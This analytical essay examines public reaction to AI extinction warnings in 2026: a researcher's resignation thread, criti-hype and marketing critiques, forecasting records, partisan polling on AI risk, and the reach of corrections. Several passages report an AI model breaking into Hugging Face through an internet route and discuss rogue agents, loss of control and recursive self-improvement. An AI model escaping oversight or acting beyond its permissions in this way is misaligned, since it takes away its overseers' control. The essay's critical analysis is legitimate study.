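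Writers on both sides changed Hubinger's reply, even though it was only a few sentences long. Stanciuc quotes it accurately, but then describes Hubinger as an "executive" whose employer "is not on a path" to a plan, dropping the word "clearly". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that Hubinger and Coxon might be "mere foot soldiers". The summary at the top of paddo's post gives the estimate as over 10 percent "this decade", combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, so it doesn't show that he expects a 10 percent chance by 2030.

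### What the thread could establish

Testimony is a kind of evidence, but its value depends on whether the speaker was in a position to know. The table shows how this applies to the main claims.

| Claim | What supports it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People at the companies think AI could kill everyone | Testimony from Coxon; Hubinger and Amodei speak for themselves | An anonymous survey of staff |
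| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Testimony from the person in charge of the work | The company's internal plans |
| AI models broke into Hugging Face | A documented incident | Logs and outside investigation |
| The companies are not acting responsibly | Coxon's judgement | Records of safety decisions |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% | Hubinger's personal estimate | Nothing directly; his record on other forecasts would help |

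Hubinger's admission that there is no plan deserves more weight than his percentage, since it describes the present state of his own work and embarrasses his employer. Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is weaker than it sounds. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

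The supporting replies are also stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Each Anthropic researcher who admits to being afraid adds separate evidence of what people there believe. Their judgments of the danger itself are less independent, like the ten posts about one paper, because they work in the same building and have probably seen much of the same evidence.

### Fear as a sales pitch

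In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that objects to a technology's advertised powers without questioning whether they are real. Vinsel mainly targeted outside critics. A documentary warning that a social media company can control its users' minds, for example, repeats what the company would like advertisers to believe. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, applies the word to technology companies' own warnings.

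*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the fullest account of how warnings could work as marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that investors will pay such prices only for an enormously powerful technology, and that none could be more powerful than one that might end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. In this view, warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, so showing that a speaker is sincere does not rebut the argument. Serazio accepts that the risks may also be real.

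Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that the extinction warnings are marketing. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, so companies seem to prefer reassurance when they pay for advertising. Commercials are aimed at customers, though, and the extinction story might work better on investors. But Serazio also describes AI as deeply unpopular, which makes it risky for a company to tell people that its product could kill them.

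A financial interest makes a warning less informative without making it false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a danger a 10 percent chance of being real. A company that profits from sounding powerful might issue a warning 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. Its warning should raise the reader's belief to about 13 percent. An employee who loses money by speaking out might do so 30 percent of the time if the danger is real and 5 percent if it isn't, so the employee's warning should raise the belief to 40 percent. In general, a company's warning is evidence against a danger only if the company is more likely to issue it when the danger isn't real.

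Coxon is closer to the employee than to the company. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that shares there vest after six, so he left with none. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeats a report that he was there for only about six weeks. paddo gives four months but also a July start date, which would leave ten weeks at most, so the two cannot both be right. He would have forfeited the shares in any of these cases. A short stay matters more to his authority on what happens inside Anthropic than to his motives.

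He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gives him a reason to exaggerate how powerful its technology is. But he also called the company reckless and raised the possibility of a ban on better models, which would probably not increase its value. Serazio's argument applies much more directly to Amodei, who runs a company that may soon sell shares to the public.

Jones writes that when AI companies ask for rules, people start to suspect regulatory capture, in which a company supports laws that cost its rivals more than itself. Readers can test this suspicion against the details of a proposal. A licence that only the richest companies could afford would fit it well, but a ban on improving models would fit it less well because it would stop the leading companies first.

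### The missing mechanism

Jones asks how AI would wipe out humanity and finds that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence. According to Jones, Hubinger's answer was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Jones says there is no evidence of that either. Ball (2026), a science writer, makes a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, since nobody needs inside knowledge to tell that story.

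Dismissing a warning that gives only a percentage chance of disaster rests on a good principle. People who want a society to slow down one of its biggest industries should explain the steps that would lead from here to disaster, because others can check those steps one at a time, which they can't do with a bare percentage.

The criticism is correct that the thread's seven social media posts don't give a mechanism, but the research has the beginnings of one. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control, and researchers can test at least the first, whether a system has the necessary abilities. Jones also concedes more than the mockery suggests, calling the existential threat "very real" and naming rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. Many people who fear extinction have these routes in mind. Amodei's essay had named recursive self-improvement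 as a concern "including at Anthropic" almost four weeks before Jones wrote that there was no evidence of it. Amodei is an interested party, which is a reason to ask for data, but his testimony is still some evidence.

People worried about AI often reply that a chess beginner can be certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. This comparison works only for someone who already accepts that an AI would be far more capable than people and would be working against them. Both points are in dispute, so the comparison can't replace the missing steps in the argument.

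Ball also reports an objection from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the Hugging Face break-in was possible because engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She adds that they could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. In a 2025 philosophical review, Torben Swoboda and colleagues examine the general form of this reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, which holds that people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. Mitchell is right that the episode showed poor security at OpenAI. Her objection is weaker as reassurance, because the argument depends on people noticing in time whenever it matters, and the engineers were not paying attention.

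Some of this disagreement may come from different ideas of what an AI system is. *Why They Disagree*, the December 2025 analysis of speakers' public arguments, traces disputes about existential risk largely to different assumptions about design and emergence. Someone who sees AI as a designed product will look for the engineer's mistake, as Mitchell does, and expect engineers to fix it. Someone who thinks complex systems develop behaviour nobody designed will see the same break-in as an early example of what to expect. More detail about the incident would not necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

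### Failed predictions and expert forecasters

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but the article's introduction argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, because insiders have a record of bad predictions and may come to believe their own myths. It adds that a Nobel prize for computer science research doesn't make someone an authority on extinction, referring to Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball thinks Hubinger's number has no basis. He applies the same standard to hopeful claims, such as the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

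Jones supplies the list of failures, but it combines promises with warnings, and some of the warnings are not yet due.

| Prediction | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates, 2004: spam gone in two years | Promise | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, fifteen years ago: a person on Mars in ten years | Promise | Wrong |
| AI industry leaders, 2023: extinction risk should be a global priority | Warning without a date | Cannot be scored |
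| Amodei, 2025: AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Warning | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026: rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months | Warning | Earliest date is March 2027 |
| Hubinger, September 2026: above 10% chance of extinction within ten years | Probability | Runs to 2036 |

Jones says the industry predicted a "blue-collar bloodbath", which is probably a reference to the jobs warning. Axios's phrase in 2025 was "white-collar bloodbath", so Jones names the wrong workers. Jones also counts the warning as failed before its deadline.

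The failed promises show that technology executives expect change to come too quickly. This is a reason to doubt Hubinger's ten-year estimate, but less of a reason to doubt that the danger exists. A fair count would also include predictions that were too slow. Hinton, for example, believed that general AI was decades away until he revised his estimate down in 2023.

Survival so far is very weak evidence against an extinction risk of 10 percent per decade. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance of extinction in any three and a half years is about 3.6 percent. Someone who thought in the spring of 2023 that the risk was equally likely to be 10 percent per decade or zero should, after three and a half years without a catastrophe, still give the 10 percent view a 49 percent chance. Nor could anyone ever record an extinction forecast as correct. But this also means that the forecasters can't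 be tested, so they earn no credit for their predictions.

Forecasts that have come due are therefore a better guide. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 percent. Both figures are far below Hubinger's, even though they cover a much longer period, which supports Ball. But when some of the tournament's shorter-term questions came due, both groups had underestimated AI. The specialists had given an AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3 percent. An AI did win gold by then. Knowledge of the field helped on that question. Whether it helps in forecasting extinction is unknown, and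 AI specialists in general are not the same group as company staff.

In the later article, for the magazine *Prospect*, Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. The story's origin does not determine whether it is true, and Ball's own examples give the argument little support. They include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book calls for the companies to be stopped. The companies did not invent the idea, though they may well have helped to spread it.

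Ball is more convincing on how the story assigns responsibility. Reports that a model had "gone rogue" presented a company's security failure as the act of a machine, and Amodei wrote about agents in his essay as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. Ball also cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's concern that talk of extinction obscures present harms such as fraud and deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues call this the distraction argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in 2025, in survey experiments with 10,800 people who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. This is direct evidence about AI and the public, but it doesn't show how legislators or newspaper editors, whom Stilgoe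 may have in mind, divide their time.

### Suspicions of a campaign

Some commentators thought the reaction too large to be spontaneous. In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, on the blog HotAir, Welborn (2026) shared an editorial from the conservative site Issues & Insights. The editorial argues that anyone who has worked in public relations knows "there are no accidents", and that because people had given the same warning for years, the sudden panic "can't be organic". The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* describes Coxon's round of interviews as a pitch for government regulation. The suspicion extends beyond conservatives. Tenbarge, a journalist who covers internet culture, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

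There was some coordination around the thread. paddo reports that the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy reposted it with comments within 15 minutes. This looks like a press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish. Companies do the same for product launches. The coordination shows that Coxon wanted attention, which nobody doubted. He was also open about wanting regulation, since the thread raises the possibility of a ban.

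An embargo also can't explain why this thread spread so much further than earlier ones. If publicists could get 100 million views at will, they would do it every week. Some accusers blame billionaires promoting AI, while others blame activists trying to restrict it. These campaigns would have nearly opposite aims, so evidence that one was funded would not support the claim about the other. paddo found the claims about money from safety fellowships weakly supported, but noted that nobody had answered them.

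An older version of the accusation included a testable prediction. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, warned that campaigners whose arguments about doom had failed would turn to warfare, the environment, jobs and children because those subjects "resonate better". It says these subjects deserve serious attention but objects to one-sided treatment of them. In September the doom argument reached more people than ever, so either the campaigners had not switched subjects as the letter predicted or the audience had changed.

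Suspicion that a warning is marketing does the most harm when it spreads to everyone who agrees with the warning, because people then see each new supporter as part of the marketing rather than as further evidence. Nguyen describes this pattern in echo chambers.

### What mockery does to a discussion

Much of the response was rude. Jones writes of "Tech Bros" and "childish hype men", and compares an astonished interviewer to the actor Owen Wilson saying "wow". People on the other side have their own insults for sceptics. With such jokes, which require no knowledge of AI, writers show which group they belong to and invite readers to join it by laughing. Heads of state can ridicule warnings too, as President Trump did that month when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

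Mockery also discourages people from asking questions. A newcomer who wants to know how an AI could escape human control may keep quiet after seeing the last person who asked get called a "doomer". On a forum for people who fear AI, someone who asks why nobody has simply switched the AI off may be mocked too. Some experimental support for this effect comes from outside AI. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson showed students videos of a comedian's jokes. Students who watched the comedian ridicule another person conformed more to other people's opinions, and were more afraid of failing, than those who watched him ridicule himself.

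In the best-known experiment on rude comments, reported in 2014 by Ashley Anderson and colleagues, 1,183 Americans read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, an antibacterial material, followed by readers' comments. Both versions of the comments made the same points for and against the technology, but one included insults, such as calling people who missed its benefits idiots. The rude comments had no clear effect on how risky readers in general thought nanotechnology was, but they widened the gap between readers who already supported the technology and those who didn't, and between more and less religious readers.

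That result deserves some caution, since differences between subgroups are often harder to replicate than overall effects. *Toxic Talk*, a related 2018 experiment by several of the same researchers, found that uncivil comments could make a news article seem more biased. If this holds for AI, insults under an accurate report of a safety result could make readers trust the report less. But most readers in 2014 probably knew little about nanosilver, while many people now have firm opinions about AI. The insults in the 2014 study also came from both sides, whereas a thread on an AI forum may mock only one.

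Ridicule can be useful because most strange claims are false, specialists have little time, and laughing at a claim is quicker than refuting it. But it raises the share of sound claims on a forum only if it deters a larger proportion of baseless claims than of sound ones. Suppose users would post 100 alarming claims about AI, of which 10 are sound. If mockery deters 80 percent of both kinds, 18 baseless claims and 2 sound ones remain, and the sound share is still 10 percent. If it still deters 80 percent of the baseless claims but only 40 percent of the sound ones, 18 and 6 remain, and the sound share rises to 25 percent.

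Mockery can separate careless warnings from careful ones only if the people doing it have looked at the claim. Ball mocked Coxon by asking whether the Hugging Face break-in was really all he had, but the question points to a particular gap that someone with a better scenario could fill. No evidence could answer the label "Tech Bros", which applies equally to a careless prediction and a careful test.

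## How AI risk became a party matter in the United States

On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation thread, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports six posts that day on Truth Social, his social network. One called the fear "even wilder" than the Russia investigation of his first term or the "Global Warming Scam". According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

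Trump's posts were a response to company heads, mainly Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had just called for more caution. But Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put it in the same category as his impeachments. That made the posts a party cue, a statement by a political leader from which supporters learn which position belongs to their side. Much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI risk existed before he wrote the posts, so they can't explain all of it.

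### Two accounts of how a fact becomes partisan

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people form beliefs in ways that protect their standing in a group. A voter's opinion about a distant danger has almost no effect on the danger, but an opinion the group rejects can lose the voter friends. The voter therefore benefits from reasoning toward whatever the group believes.

In the best-known test of this idea, published in 2017, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, with 84 percent improving compared with 75 percent of those who used it, but the raw counts make the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime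 in different cities. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the handgun ban, they were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among people who were bad with numbers, the difference was 25 points.

Later replications have often failed to find that skill with numbers makes the bias worse. The bias itself may also have a more innocent explanation, since people have reason to recheck a surprising result.

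In the other account, people reason less. Most have no time to study most issues, so they adopt the positions of politicians they trust. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this in early 2017 using Trump as the example. He had at various times supported both liberal and conservative versions of the same policies, so they could tell some people that he backed the liberal version and others that he backed the conservative one. Republicans tended to move toward whichever version they were told he backed, and those who knew least about politics moved most. The experiment covered policies such as the minimum wage, and people may not follow a leader as readily on a question of fact.

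If people are following cues from a party leader, they should change their minds when the leader does, and the least informed should follow most closely. If they are protecting their identity as party supporters, a change in the leader's tone should matter less, and the best informed should be the most divided. Both explanations could be true of the same issue at different times, if a cue first ties a belief to a party and supporters then defend it as their own.

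### The comparison with climate change

Climate change was not always a party matter. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 Gallup found that about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

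The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage of climate change. They found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common than sceptical ones from Republicans, and that scepticism among Republican voters tended to rise after the Democratic messages. This scepticism is usually attributed to Republican politicians who denied the problem, but people may also move away from positions their opponents take. If so, a Democrat who campaigns on AI risk could make Republicans less worried about it, and Trump's ridicule could make Democrats more worried.

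Some people anticipated that the same might happen with AI. In 2020 the research agenda ARCHES, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, forecast that existential risk from AI might become politicised. *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* takes its title from a joke someone made in reply to a discussion of polling on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users care about AI risk.

The comparison with climate change has limits. Climate scientists largely agreed about the cause of warming when the parties split, whereas AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on the danger of their product, while several heads of AI companies have warned about theirs. A Republican who distrusts big technology companies could see those warnings as an admission or as a trick, and neither view is naturally partisan.

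### What the polls asked

Since 2023, the pollster YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43 percent in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a gap opening between ideological groups from 2023 to September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports an even wider gap between the parties over whether AI's risks are very serious, with independents in between at 45 percent.

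Other surveys seem to contradict this. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* describes a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) conclude in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin report, that AI is still relatively nonpartisan. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast. The table adds two sources on trust and regulation: Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

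| Field dates and source | Question or answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| 2025, Pew, in Tech Brew | More concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| 7–16 October 2025, Eom and colleagues | "How risky" will AI be for society? (top two of five answers) | 48.7% | 47.0% | 2 |
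| 17–23 February 2026, Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| 17–23 February 2026, Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| 16 June–19 July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
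| 16 June–19 July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| September 2026, online by the 15th, YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
| 18–21 September 2026, YouGov | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026, Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

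The Wisconsin report is easy to misuse. It is dated June 2026, but the survey took place eight months earlier, before the summer's incidents. Its summary also wrongly reports that 84.2 percent of Republicans and 74.1 percent of Democrats expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial to society, a gap of ten points. The detailed tables show about 76 percent for both parties. The 84.2 percent is the Republican figure for risk, which someone seems to have copied into the sentence about benefits. Anyone who quotes the summary accurately will therefore report a party divide that the survey did not find.

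### Why these results do not contradict each other

Pew's question is about daily life and YouGov's is about the human race, so people can agree on one and disagree on the other. For example, a Republican and a Democrat might both worry about what chatbots do to children's schoolwork, and would then answer Pew's question the same way. They would still answer YouGov's differently if only the Democrat thought human extinction was possible. The two might also both want stricter rules, even if the Republican trusted AI companies a little and the Democrat distrusted them.

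The Annenberg survey best shows that the gap between the parties depends on the question, because the same people answered all of its questions in the same weeks. The gap was 5 points on AI's overall effect on the country, 9 on whether AI would harm privacy, 16 on jobs, 21 on the environment, and 22 on whether the government had regulated too little. Someone could cite this survey to claim either that AI divides the parties or that it doesn't, depending on which question they picked.

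The parties can also broadly agree despite a wide gap between them. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast, but more than half of Republicans thought so too. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the parties differed more over other priorities. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on the environment.

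A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread pointed out that "concerned" in YouGov's question could mean how worried people are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be. Under the second reading, someone who thinks the chance is tiny could honestly answer "very concerned." The rise among liberals might therefore mean that they think extinction has become more likely, feel more strongly about it, or want to express disapproval of the government's approach to AI.

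Voters can believe a disaster is likely without making it a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June 2026 thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter may care about AI but rank two other issues higher, or see no candidate who would do anything about it.

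YouGov's two September results are also hard to compare because one divides people by ideology and the other by party, and some Democrats are not liberals. The increase in the gap from 17 to 24 points in the table therefore does not show that the country became more divided in a week.

### What the "hoax" posts can explain

Trump's posts are unlikely to explain the gap in concern between liberals, at 61 percent, and conservatives, at 44 percent. YouGov had published those figures by 15 September, the day after the posts, which left almost no time for the posts to affect the answers. If they had persuaded conservatives that the danger was invented, conservatives' concern should have fallen, but it was 45 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2026. Nearly all of the gap came from a 19-point rise in concern among liberals.

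There were smaller signs of a gap months earlier. In a YouGov survey about technology in general that was online by March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

This does not rule out an effect of party cues in general, because Trump had signaled his position on AI well before the posts. ABC News notes that he had long resisted new rules and that he revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025. If a Republican president had spent that year warning about AI, conservative concern might have risen along with liberal concern. Polls without a comparison group cannot show whether Trump's cues kept conservative concern flat.

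The two later polls, from 18–21 and 24–28 September, could reflect some effect of the posts, but the party gap they measured may be older than the posts. The Annenberg survey had already found a 22-point gap on regulation in the summer. Isolating the effect would require asking the same people the same questions shortly before and after 14 September. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, so a third wave could at least show which of them had changed their minds since July.

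Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported on 19 November that he had told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, though he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". The last poll in the table ended on 28 September, too early to measure whether Republicans followed him. A poll in the coming months would be a fair test of the two accounts. If Republican concern rises, supporters are probably taking their cue from the president. If it doesn't, dismissing AI risk may have become part of being a Republican, or his message may just have been too mixed to follow.

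The public also doesn't seem to favor either party on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party with it. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

### Other causes of the gap

Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI depends partly on which party holds the White House. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, the Republican share had fallen to 61 percent and the Democratic share had risen to 74 percent. Concern about AI in daily life shifted in the same direction. According to Tech Brew, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, but that lead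 had disappeared by 2025.

But the change of president cannot fully explain the party gap. Eom and colleagues found no party gap in perceived risk in October 2025, when Trump had been in office for almost nine months. Unless the difference in results comes from the questions asked, something that happened later must have contributed.

The companies' political ties are a plausible reason that AI risk became a party matter. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. It had angered the administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Democrats who have come to see OpenAI as an ally of Trump have a new reason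 to think it reckless. But reputation scores don't measure fear of AI, so this link is a guess.

The Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's own incidents and Coxon's thread can explain why concern about AI risk rose, but not why it rose on only one side, since news of them was available to both parties. If such events caused the gap, liberals and conservatives must have heard different amounts about them or interpreted them differently.

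There is a little evidence that Democrats have heard more about AI than Republicans. In the Annenberg survey, 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about it. The content of partisan news explains the difference in concern between the parties less well. In the American coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied, right-biased outlets were the ones that focused on AI escaping control. If readers had simply absorbed that message, conservatives should now be more frightened of AI than liberals, though right-leaning outlets may have changed their approach since 2024.

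Age might also contribute, since younger Americans lean Democratic and worry more about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that their concern was still rising in June. But the age gap in the Wisconsin survey was evidently not enough to create a party gap. The parties were still level, although 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 saw AI as highly risky for society, compared with 44 percent of those 65 and over.

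Opinion on data centres provides the best evidence that people do not always follow their leaders. Trump championed data centres, and EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a 2025 poll from an energy institute in Chicago, found Democrats more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment. Yet between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, slightly more than the rise from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. People depend much more on whom they trust when judging the chance that AI will end humanity, because they cannot check it for themselves as they can a local building site or an electricity bill.

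The most likely explanation combines several of these causes. A change of president and the companies' new alliances reduced Democrats' trust, and the incidents of 2026 then alarmed the people who already had the least trust. Years of reassurance from Trump may have kept concern from rising among Republicans as well. The order of events fits this explanation, but no study has tested it.

### From national polls to forums

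National polls do not show what people on r/singularity or Hacker News believe, because forum users are self-selected and the published party splits do not separate them from everyone else. The nearest substitute is Annenberg's breakdown by how often people use AI, since people who discuss AI online probably use it more than average. In the summer, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. That 25-point difference is five times the gap between the parties on the same question, so an AI forum could differ from the public far more because of its users' experience with AI than because of their politics.

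The best evidence of a connection is that the idea of a manufactured panic circulated online before the president made it a party cue. Basu reports that in the week before the "hoax" posts, as warnings spread on social media, Trump's adviser David Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast *All-In* suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. Sacks had earlier described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In Basu's account, Trump added his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling.

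Nobody has measured how far the cue then spread back to the forums. The Facebook research on unread political links suggests that if "AI risk is a hoax" and "AI could kill us all" become slogans for opposing parties, a safety result that seems to support either slogan may spread further among people who have not read even the news story about it.

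## How far corrections catch up

A correction can undo a false account of an AI result only if it reaches the people who believed the account, convinces them, and gives them another explanation. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read messages about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later message said the closet had been empty. Most readers could recall this correction, but many still brought up the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They mentioned these much less often if they had also read about evidence of arson.

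### How much of a corrected claim remains

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Corrections did not completely remove the effect of false claims, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no effect) and only just statistically significant. So on average, people who read a correction mostly accept it.

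The effect of corrections varied considerably around the average. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim several times, when it had come from a credible source, or when the correction was late. A false story about AI often meets all three conditions. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's existing views and, as Walter and Tukachinsky also found, came from whoever had made the false claim.

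An earlier meta-analysis, Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018), measured how far corrections shift belief, so a higher number here means a more effective correction. The average correlation was 0.35, but it was 0.48 for claims that researchers had invented and only 0.14 for claims already in circulation. It was 0.27 for health and 0.15 for politics. Neither meta-analysis gives a separate figure for AI, but these results suggest that a well-known AI story will be harder to correct than most laboratory examples, and that correction will get harder as AI risk becomes a partisan issue.

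### Whether the correction arrives in time

The best measurements of reach come from Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to posts. Users write and rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on only 16.9 percent of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted average of posts that had no displayed note but had spread in the same way before its note appeared.

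| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The gap between the columns comes from delay and implies that about three-quarters of the reposts and 60 percent of the views had already happened when the note appeared. If all 40,078 posts had been equally popular, the notes would have prevented only about 2 percent of their reposts, although some of the posts without notes may have been accurate.

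According to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), the median wait for a first note on a health post was 10.4 hours, and raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. However, 87.9 percent of notes never got a verdict because they did not collect enough ratings. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that raters judged only 10.1 percent of health notes helpful. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since July 2025, which could shorten the wait for a first note but not the wait for a verdict.

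The notes themselves seem accurate and believable. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Americans of all political leanings trusted notes that gave context more than bare warning labels. That fits the warehouse fire experiment, since a label marks a claim as false without explaining what happened.

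Not all the evidence is favourable. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) concludes that there is too little data to judge how well notes work, and cites a finding that they can draw attention to misleading posts. None of these studies focuses on AI safety, where notes could do worse. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI risk, it may be hard for a note on an AI post to win approval from both.

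### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) described chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers trained a model on 5,808 negotiations between people, then had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for good deals. When both copies learned from the practice, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers let only one of them learn. The paper mentions this briefly, as a training detail.

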